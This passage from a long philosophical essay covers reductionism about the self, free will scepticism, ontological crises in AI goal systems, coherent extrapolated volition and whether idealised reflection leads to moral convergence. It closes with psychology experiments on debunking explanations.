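- *Fairness applies more widely.* Suppose we impose a hardship on a child so that he will benefit as an adult. This usually seems fair because he is the one who gains. If the child and the adult are only weakly connected, it becomes more like burdening one person to benefit another. This leads away from utilitarianism.
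- *Fairness matters less.* If the boundaries between lives are less deep, it matters less whose life a benefit or burden falls in. Few people would let total suffering increase so that nations could have equal shares of it over the centuries, and we may come to think of lives in the same way. This leads towards utilitarianism.

Parfit thinks utilitarianism gains some plausibility overall, but he does not say how much. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) strongly disagrees with Parfit's case for a more impersonal ethics.

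On an extreme view of fairness, only the deep further fact, which reductionists deny, could let a later benefit make up for an earlier burden. Nothing would then make up for past suffering, even within one life. Equality would apply to people's experiences at each moment, and relieving the worst of them would come first. This comes close to negative utilitarianism, which gives preventing suffering priority over promoting happiness. So people who all accept reductionism could end up as ordinary utilitarians, as negative utilitarians or as egalitarians who apply fairness within lives as well as between them.

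### Did ordinary concerns ever depend on a deep self?

Each of the extreme views assumes that only a deep further fact justified people's ordinary concerns. The philosopher Mark Johnston denies this. In *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, Bělohrad (2014) reports that Johnston thinks concerns such as self-concern are justified without the support of any metaphysical theory, at least until someone gives a reason against them. A mother meeting her son at the airport is glad that he is the person coming through the gate. She probably has no theory about what makes him the same person who left, so discovering that he has no soul would not take away her reason to be glad.

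Parfit replies in *The Unimportance of Identity*. Suppose that all of a man's brain cells have a fatal defect and surgeons will replace them with healthy duplicates. They could do this in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain, or they could remove all the defective cells before inserting any new ones. On one common view, the man survives the first method but dies in the second. Parfit argues that the methods differ only in the order in which the surgeons work, which cannot matter in itself. He concludes that it cannot matter that the man would cease to exist, because that fact consists only in this difference in order. Johnston calls this an Argument from Below. He reverses it into an Argument from Above, on which the order matters because it decides whether the man survives, and survival matters.

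Johnston also objects that, by Parfit's reasoning, nothing matters at all if everything consists in facts about particles and no fact about a particle matters in itself. Parfit answers that his principle applies only where the higher-level fact is a matter of how we describe what happens. Someone who knew which cells the surgeons would replace, and in what order, would need only to understand the word "person" to work out whether the man survived. But knowing how every particle in his body moved would not be enough to work out everything about him, even with an understanding of our words.

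This answer avoids nihilism. Parfit is also more convincing about the surgeons, since few people would pay much to have the operations done in a particular order. But in ordinary life, identity and psychological connections always go together, so it is hard to show that a person who cares about her own old age is caring about the wrong thing.

Christine Korsgaard argues that the unity of a person has a practical basis. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, she imagines that the two halves of someone's brain disagree about what to do and send opposite orders to the limbs. Because the halves share one body, the person could do nothing until they settled their differences. A person must therefore be one agent at any given moment in order to act. Acting also requires unity over time, because careers, friendships and even healthy habits make sense only for someone who will still be there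 to continue them. Korsgaard thinks that people are each one person because they lead one life, and not the other way round, as they usually assume. Parfit compares a person to a nation, but she prefers the comparison to a state, which exists because its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together and not because of some deep underlying fact.

Her argument explains very well why someone with long-term plans has to identify with her future self. It is less helpful with the boy who smokes, if few of his plans extend into old age. It also does little to explain why people dread future pain even when it wouldn't interfere with their plans. Korsgaard expects many readers to feel that she has bypassed what is most unsettling in Parfit's arguments. Bělohrad thinks that such concerns do need a metaphysical theory to justify them.

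Another worry is that reductionism may weaken concern for others as well as for oneself. A father who saves for his daughter's old age assumes that the girl he loves will be the one who benefits. If only a deep further fact about identity could give her a reason to care specially about herself at seventy, it is unclear why he should care specially about that old woman either. The philosopher Vinit Haksar raises a similar worry about suffering in general. If there are no lasting individuals, he asks, "why should we get so worked up about suffering in the world?"

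Parfit partly agrees with Haksar. If the lack of a deep self means that nothing can make up for past suffering, it also makes long suffering in a single life less bad. But each moment of pain hurts just as much, and knowing that the pain will continue still makes it harder to bear. An impartial utilitarian therefore keeps most of her reasons to relieve suffering. The father's special concern is more vulnerable, unless he accepts the Moderate Claim for his daughter as well as for himself. Kahane's dilemma for utilitarians is similar, since the reasoning that removes a rival to benevolence also threatens part of what benevolence is about.

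### If nobody has free will

In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do. One of his examples is a person who goes to a shop with a ten-pound note to buy the last cake. Outside, someone is collecting money for Oxfam. It seems entirely up to the shopper whether to buy the cake or give the money away.

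Suppose she gives the money away. She does so because of the way she is, for instance because she is generous. To be ultimately responsible for giving, she would have to be responsible for being generous. Even if she once decided to become more generous, she made that decision because of the way she was then, so she would have to be responsible for that too. The regress can only end in genes and early experiences that she didn't choose. A random event in her brain that tipped the balance would not make her responsible either, since she would not be responsible for the event. The conclusion therefore does not depend on whether determinism is true.

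Strawson means a very deep kind of responsibility, one that would make it fair to send some people to heaven and others to hell. Compatibilists, who think that free will is possible even if everything has a cause, usually deny that responsibility for an act requires responsibility for one's character. They think it is enough that the woman understood her options, acted for reasons and was not forced. Parfit compares the dispute over whether determinism rules out desert to the one about desert and the self, and he allows that perhaps neither side of the determinism dispute has refuted the other. Strawson's regress shows that people lack this deep responsibility, but whether they need it to deserve blame is a question about value.

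Free will sceptics, who think people lack the control needed to deserve blame or praise, disagree about how much else would have to change. Derk Pereboom is optimistic, and argues in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that society could still detain dangerous criminals for the same reason it may quarantine people with a deadly infection. Infected people have done nothing to deserve confinement, so the authorities should treat them well and confine them no longer than necessary. Criminals should be treated the same way, and also helped to reform. Pereboom would give up resentment and indignation, since they assume that their target deserves them, but he thinks sorrow and disappointment can serve much the same purpose between friends. Love would remain, since parents love babies who have done nothing to earn it.

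Saul Smilansky, in *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), agrees that people lack ultimate free will but thinks it would be dangerous for them to realise this. One danger is that they might become more willing to punish the innocent. Most people think it far worse to imprison an innocent man than a guilty one because only the guilty man deserves it. Parfit observes that someone who does not believe in desert can hold that punishing the guilty is just as bad as punishing the innocent. Pereboom would treat everyone as we now treat the innocent, but Smilansky fears that people might come to care less about innocence. He also fears that someone facing a difficult duty might excuse himself in advance by reasoning that if he fails, he could not have done otherwise. Most people already believe in free will, so Smilansky recommends leaving the illusion alone instead of trying to create one. His fears and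 Pereboom's hopes are largely predictions about behaviour, and psychologists have tested some of them.

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, had already argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that a theory such as determinism has little bearing on whether we hold one another responsible. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Resentment and gratitude are responses to the goodwill or ill will that people show us. We put them aside when someone did not know what he was doing, or when he is a small child or severely mentally ill. Determinism would not mean that everyone belongs to one of those groups. Strawson also thought that these attitudes are too deeply rooted in human relationships for a general theory to make us give them up. If we could choose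 whether to keep them, he added, it would be sensible to decide by asking what human life would gain or lose.

Strawson's position resembles Johnston's, since both think that the concern came before any theory to justify it. He is probably right that few people could live entirely without resentment. But explanations can weaken particular resentments. Someone who learns that a cruel colleague grew up with violent parents often feels less anger and more pity, without deciding that the colleague is ill. A person who knew the full causes of everyone's behaviour might react this way much more often, and Strawson's argument does not show how much resentment would remain.

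Korsgaard's reply to Parfit also applies to free will. Following Kant, she distinguishes two standpoints from which people can view their own actions. When they explain or predict their actions, they see them as the result of natural causes. When they decide what to do, they must think of themselves as free, because waiting to see which desire wins is not deciding. A woman deciding whether to put money in a charity tin outside a shop therefore has a good reason to set aside Galen Strawson's argument against free will while she makes up her mind. It is less clear that this gives her a reason to blame the next customer for not giving.

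### When a value loses its object

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), the AI researcher Peter de Blanc describes a general version of this problem. An artificial agent has a goal stated in terms of its ontology, its model of what the world contains. Suppose the goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and the model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell how good any state of the world is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent cannot make plans until it has translated its goal into the new model.

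He works through a very simple case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The agent's goal is a function U that gives each old location a value, so it needs a map φ from the new locations to the old ones. The value of a new location is then U(φ(location)), or an average if φ spreads a location over several old ones. De Blanc looked for the map that would let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. The best one a computer found in ten runs was roughly this:

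| New location | Corresponding old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been to stand at old location 3, new location 4 would have full value and new location 3 about half. An all-or-nothing goal would become a matter of degree, much as Parfit thinks responsibility for past crimes does. De Blanc admits that someone could instead tell the original agent to stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected. He calls his method ad hoc, and its search found several different maps that no small change would improve.

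In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change. When a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins, which the new model does not include. Dai argues that people face the same problem, since human values refer to a self, other people and the pains that people feel, none of which are basic in physics. People avoid crashing by keeping their old picture of the world and using physics only when they need it. Dai doubts that this will work in a future where people can make many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

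LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai thinks that is a mild case at most, because a former believer can keep the rest of her picture of the world, including herself and other people. Losing the self would go deeper. He also suggests that there may be no good solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled translation of their values, but evolution put human values together haphazardly and there may be no such translation, in which case nihilism might be the correct response.

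Suppose that a woman of thirty is saving for her old age and becomes convinced that Parfit is right about the self. She has always thought she should save because she will be the one who is old. She could now respond in at least three ways:

| Response | What she decides her concern was for | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the value | A lasting self, which doesn't exist | Gives her old age no special priority |
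| Translate it | Someone closely connected to her | Keeps saving, perhaps less for the most distant years |
| Extend it | Anyone who will be old and in need | Shares her savings with other people's old age |

Dropping the value follows the Extreme Claim, and translating it follows the Moderate Claim. Parfit partly extended it when he became less concerned about himself and more concerned about others. Mark Johnston later went further in *Surviving Death*, where, according to a review, he argues that selves do not exist and that extremely good people literally survive in the rest of humanity.

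The woman can't work out from her past which response is correct. The old woman she was saving for was herself, was closely connected to her and was going to need the money, so she never had to ask which of these she cared about. Learning more about brains or physics would not settle the question either, since someone could know all the facts and still choose any of the three responses. De Blanc's method would favour translation because it keeps as much of the old structure as possible, but preferring to keep that structure is itself a value. A realist can say that one of the responses is right, though perhaps nobody can tell which. On Street's constructivism, the right response for the woman is whichever she would settle on after reflection, and another woman with the same information might settle on a different one.

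Doubts about free will leave people with similar choices. A commenter on Dai's post observed that, faced with evidence that humans are physical systems, some people deny it and others change what they mean by free will. Pereboom instead gives up the belief that people deserve blame.

In ordinary life these differences may stay small. Most people would probably go on saving for their old age whichever theory they accepted, just as Parfit remained much more concerned about his own future than about a stranger's. The differences would matter more in the future that Dai describes. If the woman could make ten copies of herself, each closely connected to her, she would have a special reason to provide for all ten in old age if she had translated her concern for her own future, but for none of them if she had dropped it.

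## Would idealised reflection lead everyone to the same values?

Street lets the woman's own reflection settle what her savings should be for. Other philosophers have given this authority to someone who reasons better than any actual person. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, has no stake in the outcome and is never inconsistent. His proposal gives everyone the same morality only if all such observers would react the same way.

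In ideal-adviser theories, each person's adviser is an idealised version of themselves. Peter Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so in Railton's view clear fluids are good for him. Other people's advisers don't have to agree with Lonnie's. But Michael Smith, who held that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want, expected all fully rational people to want the same things.

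### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI when their own morality may be badly mistaken. He proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It should then act on those wishes where they agree.

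In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that, on reflection, Fred would not want to kill Steve. Fred would in effect be using a debunking argument against his own judgement. The argument works because he already rejects hatred as a reason to kill. Someone who thought hatred was a good reason could learn the same fact about his own motive and still want to kill.

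Yudkowsky did not assume that the wishes of billions of people would fit together. If the extrapolation became too uncertain or contradictory, he wanted the AI to stop and call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely". He allowed that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense, and he thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to discover.

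Yudkowsky hoped for enough agreement to prevent disasters, which is less than people would need to decide what to create. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He later wrote in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagree about pizza toppings.

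If one way of extrapolating people's wishes produced no agreement, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers to try a few others. Any agreement they then found would be weaker evidence that people's values converge, because someone who tries enough definitions of "what people would want" may find one on which they agree. Yudkowsky recognised this danger and wanted only a small number of attempts.

Reflection could also lead people to agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that 80% of people are selfish at heart and would vote to let anyone with a powerful enough computer create conscious beings and torture them. He found no way to rule this out in advance without imposing the programmers' values on everyone. His safeguard was a person who would look at the result before the AI acted on it and could only approve it or switch the AI off.

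### Why people might come to agree

Many moral disagreements depend on disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one expects doctors to press frail patients into it and the other does not. Moral realists such as Richard Boyd and James Rachels have argued that much moral disagreement comes from ignorance of the facts, and others blame bad reasoning or stubbornness. If so, people who knew more and reasoned better would disagree less.

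Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect agreement. When two groups hate each other, their wishes cancel out, but the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. So even if hatred and universal love were equally common, only the love would affect the combined result. This argument works if each hatred is matched by an opposing one. It doesn't work for a small group that everyone else dislikes, or for animals, which have no hatred of humans to offset human indifference.

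History offers some support too. Slavery was once common and is now condemned almost everywhere. Michael Smith argued that the best explanation for such growing agreement is that there are moral facts and people can come to know them. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that moral views can converge for reasons unrelated to rational debate, so a moral realist needs a detailed history showing that people came to agree for the right reasons.

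Some moral agreement has come about partly through political pressure, not through reflection alone. In 1890, after years of pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. Many countries gave up slave trading partly because Britain pressed them to. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give these examples in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. The essay argues against relying on moral convergence. From feedback on their drafts, Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of readers believed in convergence so strongly that they thought even a world dictator would have a good chance, under the right conditions, of working out what is valuable and pursuing it.

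### Agreement that may not last

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with very different values now want many of the same things because those things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure is good and someone who thinks people should get what they want both favour curing diseases. Once medicine has cured the diseases, they will want different things. The first may try to create beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and the second may think such lives nearly worthless. Even Darwin's bees and humans, if they had to live together, might agree to ban theft and keep promises while still disagreeing about whether to kill one's brothers.

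People also gain from conforming, because anyone who voices an unusual moral view risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade or work with others. Much apparent agreement may therefore be politeness, although people who conform outwardly for long enough often come to believe what they say.

The trend towards liberal values over the past two centuries is also weak evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that values might be quite different if China had industrialised first, or that liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies. Modern people also judge past values by their own, so history would seem to them to have moved in the right direction whichever way it went. Values may not even be converging. A note to the essay cites a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that Western countries have moved away from the rest of the world over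 the past forty years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality, though Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not checked it.

Their most general point is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same spot will be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will put them far apart.

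### An illustration with two random walks

A note in *Convergence and Compromise* makes this comparison with a simple model, in which reflection is a random walk across a plane and each point on the plane represents a possible set of values. The example below uses the same idea with invented numbers.

If two people start with the same values, and each step of reflection independently moves each person's values one unit in a random direction, their values will tend to drift apart. Each step adds 1, on average, to the square of a person's distance from the start. After *n* steps, each person is typically √*n* units from the start, and the two are typically √(2*n*) units apart, which is about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000.

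Now suppose that something also pulls both people towards one shared point, so that each keeps only 0.9 of their distance from it before each random step. Each person's average squared distance from the point, v, settles where v = 0.81v + 1, which gives v = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The typical gap between the two people is then √(2/0.19), or about 3.2, however long they go on. If each person is instead pulled towards a separate point, the gap settles near the distance between those points. Finally, suppose that nothing pulls either person towards a fixed point, but each moves 5% of the way towards the other at every step.

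| What guides the two people | Typical gap after 100 steps | Typical gap after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 141 |
| A pull towards one shared point | 3 | 3 |
| Pulls towards two points 50 units apart | 50 | 50 |
| A pull towards each other | 3 | 3 |

Thinking faster lets people reflect further, but their values will converge only if something draws them together. Learning the facts might do this, as the euthanasia example suggests, and realists may think that moral truth does. If people's deepest attitudes differ, as those of Street's coherent eccentrics do, each person's reflection may lead to a different endpoint, in which case more reflection won't bring them closer to one another.

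It would be hard to tell from early reflection which row people were in. After ten steps, the typical gap between two people is 4.5 if nothing guides them and 3.0 if a shared point does, and the chance variation between pairs is larger than that difference. So even if people who have only begun to reflect agree fairly well, their agreement is weak evidence about where their values will end up.

In the last row the two people agree permanently, but their shared values keep drifting. After 10,000 steps the point midway between them is typically about 71 units from where they started. This bears on Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up farther together", because people who influence one another may end up with similar values that nobody would have chosen at the beginning.

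The model is crude. Real arguments do not push people in random directions, and if each new argument changed people's views much less than the one before, people could stop drifting apart even without any pull. The plane itself might sometimes change, as when people stop believing in a lasting self and have to decide what their old values were about.

### Unwelcome truths and free parameters

Moral realists can expect reflection to bring people's beliefs together, since everyone is looking for the same truth. Forethought argues that people might still not act on that truth. It would probably seem strange to them if it had no connection to what they already want. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after thousands of years of reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests before anyone else's, but few people would cancel the present because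 of this.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can sincerely believe that something is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If this is possible, people might all come to accept the true morality and still ignore it. If it is impossible, they may avoid moral arguments so as not to be changed by them, as some people now avoid listening to appeals for charity. Clever advisers would not necessarily help, because politicians generally choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people may use AI advisers in the same way.

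Antirealists think that what is valuable depends on people's own attitudes, so they do not have to worry about unwelcome truths, but they have less reason to expect people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that ethics contains many "free parameters", choices that neither facts nor logic can settle. Even if two people became utilitarians who thought that only pleasure mattered, they would still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant, and these might include experiences that no human brain can have. They would also have to agree on how a mild pleasure lasting a year compares with an intense one lasting a minute. People who are not utilitarians have more such choices, such as how much weight to give to knowledge, beauty or equality.

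People can also reflect in different ways. One person may give up a firm conviction for the sake of a simpler theory, while another keeps the conviction and accepts a messier theory. They may differ in how far they are willing to move from their present values, or in whether they mind being inconsistent. If they disagree about how to reflect, correcting all their factual and logical mistakes need not lead them to the same values.

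These arguments are strong against precise agreement but much weaker against rough agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a high standard for agreement because they think only a narrow range of futures would contain most of the possible value. On this view, two utilitarians who disagree slightly about the best experience may each think the other's ideal world lacks almost all the possible value. Yudkowsky needed much less agreement, at least to begin with. People can agree that nobody should starve or be tortured without settling any of the questions above.

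Some readers of the essay replied that, after reflection, they expect they would want other people to get what those people want, particularly people who now resemble them. People who wanted this for each other would have little to fight about even if their tastes differed. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison is a good warning against confidence, but it applies just as well to confidence that people will grow apart.

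People who never agree might still do well by trading. If most people wanted an ordinary pleasant civilisation and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a good future is more likely to come through bargains like this than through everyone adopting the same values. They also warn that some groups might make threats to get a better bargain, and that carrying out those threats could destroy much of what the bargains gained.

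### Which idealised self, and why obey it?

The essay refers readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) for the problem of procedure. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that people should value what their ideal selves would value, but he doubts that anyone has a single ideal self.

An ideal self is usually supposed to know everything relevant. No human brain could hold that much, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, performing a computation that has no human name and is probably not conscious. He tells Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe is a wiser version of himself or an alien that began as him.

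The order in which people learn things may also affect the values they reach. Someone who happens to meet an admirer of the Stoics at twenty may read Seneca, make different friends and find later arguments for a life of pleasure unattractive. If she had heard those arguments first, she might have found Seneca cold. Both versions of her could eventually read all the same books and still disagree.

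Carlsmith considers a rule that might exclude influences that have nothing to do with good reasons. Under this rule, a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked equally well for any conclusion. This is close to Kahane's idea of an off-track process. But most people came to love their home town through a process that would have attached them to any other town, and few think they should therefore stop loving it. A realist can say that a process is bad if it leads people away from the truth about value, but a subjectivist cannot, because she thinks the right process determines what is valuable for her.

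Someone choosing a process of idealised reflection could rely on her present attitudes. But these may conflict, her choice might depend on the weather or the book she had just read, and she would have no way to find out that she had chosen badly. If she leaves the choice to her ideal self, she needs to know already which self is ideal, which makes the method circular. Requiring the resulting self to approve of the process that made it does not help, because successful brainwashing can pass that test.

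Even the demand for consistency leaves choices open. Carlsmith's example is Giovanni, who thinks he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. These beliefs cannot all be true, so he has to give up at least one. He might decide that he must give the money, that distance matters after all, or that he may let the nearby child drown.

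A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend would not have to obey, because what he would value under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith thinks people can take advice from many imagined versions of themselves, but at some point they have to decide what to value instead of trying to discover what they would have decided.

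### How much the objections leave standing

Yudkowsky had already noticed that it is circular to ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, since the question assumes a definition. He proposed first giving people more knowledge and faster thinking, then asking them what they mean by wisdom, and then repeating the process with people who are wiser by that definition. This gives the process a starting point, but the order in which people acquire the knowledge could still affect where it ends. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be several stable end points and did not mind which one people reached, as long as it was a good place to live.

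Another possible reply to the problem of order is that fully informed people would know about it. Most people dislike the thought that their values depend on which argument they heard first, so they would keep reflecting until the order no longer mattered. This would work for some beliefs. A juror who learns that she is harsher when the prosecution speaks first can try to imagine the speeches in the opposite order. But if a woman learns that she would be a Stoic after one sequence of books and a hedonist after another, knowing this does not settle which she should be. She might compromise between the two, choose at random, or stay as she is.

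Carlsmith thinks the idealised versions of a person may agree about a lot. Hardly any of them would want to devote the universe to making helium or spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly all of them would condemn something the person is about to do, she has a good reason to reconsider, even though they disagree about much else. This partial agreement is enough to correct serious mistakes, and it fits Yudkowsky's view that distant future selves should find it easier to forbid things than to demand them.

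The objections also matter more to some people than to others. Someone with no view on whether it is good to create more happy people, for example, has little to lose by accepting the answer she would reach through a reasonable process of reflection. A person who is certain that she should protect her children could lose something she cares about deeply. If several processes would lead to different answers, it is hard to see why she should give up her conviction because of one of them.

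### People with enhanced minds

The ideal reasoners discussed so far are imaginary, but some philosophers want to make real people more intelligent, and they expect people's values to change as a result. Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that people have made slow progress in philosophy because their brains are badly suited to it. Forethought quotes his comparison of the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, people with better brains might settle questions that have divided philosophers for centuries.

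In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom used an ideal-adviser theory from the philosopher David Lewis to explain why present people should welcome such changes. On Bostrom's version, something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Enhanced people might discover things worth having that nobody can now appreciate, much as a child cannot appreciate some of the pleasures of adult life. Bostrom thinks these could already be values for present people, because a person's values depend on their current dispositions.

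This is reassuring only if the enhanced person is the right judge, and Carlsmith questions that with his story about the galaxy-sized brain. He also imagines a machine that produces such intense bliss that nearly everyone who spends time in it comes to regard this bliss as the highest good. These people may have learned how good the experience is, or the machine may have addicted them. They know the experience better than anyone else, but this does not settle which has happened. Similarly, if a treatment made people cleverer but less attached to their families, outsiders could not easily tell whether they had seen through a prejudice or lost the ability to love.

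Moorhouse and MacAskill expect enhancement to make people more different from one another. Some people would stay roughly as they are, some would alter their bodies and brains, and others might copy their minds into computers and then change themselves in many different ways. In terms of the random walk, each would take larger steps, and many would choose different directions. If Bostrom is right about philosophy, better reasoning may also pull them towards a shared point. Nobody has yet raised an adult's intelligence by anything like the amount these writers have in mind, so there are no enhanced people whose values we could compare.

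Yudkowsky advised people who could alter themselves to go slowly. Going slowly lets each version of a person judge the next before changing further. But a woman could approve of every small change and still become someone she would have rejected at the start, because the first ninety-nine changes will have shaped how she judges the hundredth.

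## Experiments that tell people where their beliefs come from, or that free will and the self are illusions

Psychologists cannot study people with enhanced minds, but they can give ordinary people some of the knowledge such minds would have. They have told volunteers what happens in the brain of someone who believes in God, suggested that morality is relative, and presented free will as an illusion. They then looked for changes in the volunteers' confidence or behaviour. The prompts took minutes to read or hear, and other researchers who repeated the experiments could not reproduce some of the best-known results.

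### How people react to debunking explanations

Kahane's schema describes how people ought to reason about the causes of their beliefs. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo tested how people actually do so. In their first experiment, 173 American adults read about a man, Michael, who states one of his beliefs during a brain scan. The belief could be scientific (germs cause some diseases), religious (there is a God) or moral (killing an innocent person is wrong). Michael learns that a fictional brain region was active as he spoke, and later reads about the region in a reliable textbook, which came in three versions. Participants rated how his confidence should change, from −3 (much more confident that the belief is false) to +3 (much more confident that it is true).

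| What the textbook tells Michael about the region | Average recommended change |
|---|---|
| Beliefs that go with activity there are usually true | +1.36 |
| It is active when people express beliefs of this kind | +0.83 |
| Beliefs that go with activity there are usually false | −0.40 |

People therefore accept the basic idea of a debunking argument, since they thought that evidence of an unreliable process should reduce confidence. More surprisingly, they recommended extra confidence when they learned only that the region was active. Every belief involves some brain activity, so activity alone gives Michael no reason to become more or less confident.

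Moral beliefs were an exception: participants did not think Michael should lose confidence in one even if the region was usually associated with false beliefs. This may be reasonable, because someone who is almost certain that killing an innocent person is wrong could conclude that the textbook is mistaken. But only about twenty people would have read this combination, and the difference from other beliefs may be due to chance. *Because the Brain Agrees*, an earlier account of the research by Plunkett, Lombrozo and Buchak, reported no significant difference in how people responded to the three kinds of belief.

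The researchers suspected that participants had taken the neutral textbook to mean that Michael's brain was working normally, and had treated this as a sign that his belief was reliable. In a second experiment, they told 107 people that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. Participants who then read that Michael's region was working normally still thought he should become more confident (+0.75), while those who read that it was working abnormally recommended almost no change on average (−0.06).

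A third experiment, with 258 people, used explanations from genetics, cognitive psychology and childhood development as well as neuroscience. One version stated that people are more likely to hold a belief if they have the normal form of a certain gene. Normal causes again led participants to recommend more confidence (+0.34), while abnormal ones had no reliable effect (−0.17). It made no difference whether Michael accepted or rejected a claim. So participants would encourage both a believer whose faith came from a normal process and an atheist whose disbelief came from one, even though normal functioning cannot be a good sign of truth in both cases.

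The fourth experiment comes closest to the evolutionary arguments. Its 196 participants read that people with a certain pattern of brain activity are more likely to believe in God. Some read that the pattern came from a brain system "doing what it evolved to do", and others that it came from a defect. Participants thought Michael, who believes in God and has the pattern, should become more confident if his brain was doing what it evolved to do (+0.39) and less confident if it was defective (−0.45). Whether the pattern was said to be common or rare made no difference.

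Street and Joyce would draw nearly the opposite conclusion, since they take the evolution of our moral sense as a reason for doubt. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed that natural selection favours true beliefs, which Street denies for beliefs about value. Most people who heard only that a moral belief had evolved would therefore probably keep it, and some might hold it more firmly. Someone who understood natural selection better would see why an evolved origin might be a problem. Whether she then lost confidence would depend on how she answered the realists' objections, which the experiments did not cover.

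Some of the results suggest that debunking explanations could drive people further apart. In the third experiment, participants said they would become more confident in their own belief after reading that the opposite belief had an abnormal cause, but not after reading that their own did. The fifth experiment asked 539 people about an imagined discovery, for example that people who have tiny seizures in one part of the brain are more likely to believe in God. Participants said whether they would accept the finding, whether schools should teach it and whether someone ought to replicate it first. Atheists were more sceptical of findings that traced atheism to an abnormal process than of findings that traced it to a normal one. For belief in God, they were more sceptical of findings that traced it to a normal process. Religious participants showed no clear difference.

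If two opposed groups learned the same facts about where both sides' beliefs came from, each might accept the facts that count against the other side. But the effects were small, and people who reflected for longer might notice that they were applying a double standard. All the participants were Americans on one website, and the explanations described processes that accompany a belief but may not produce it. The researchers excluded about half the people who began the third and fourth experiments, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but the main results were the same when they included everyone who had finished.

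### Telling people that morality is real or relative

Mackie thought people who stopped believing in objective values might care less about things, at least for a while. Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested a related idea near subway stations in Boston. Durwin stopped 138 passers-by to raise money for a charity that helps poor children, and asked two-thirds of them a leading question first. The realist question was whether they agreed that some things are just right or wrong wherever in the world you come from. The antirealist question was whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. All but one of the people asked a question said yes.

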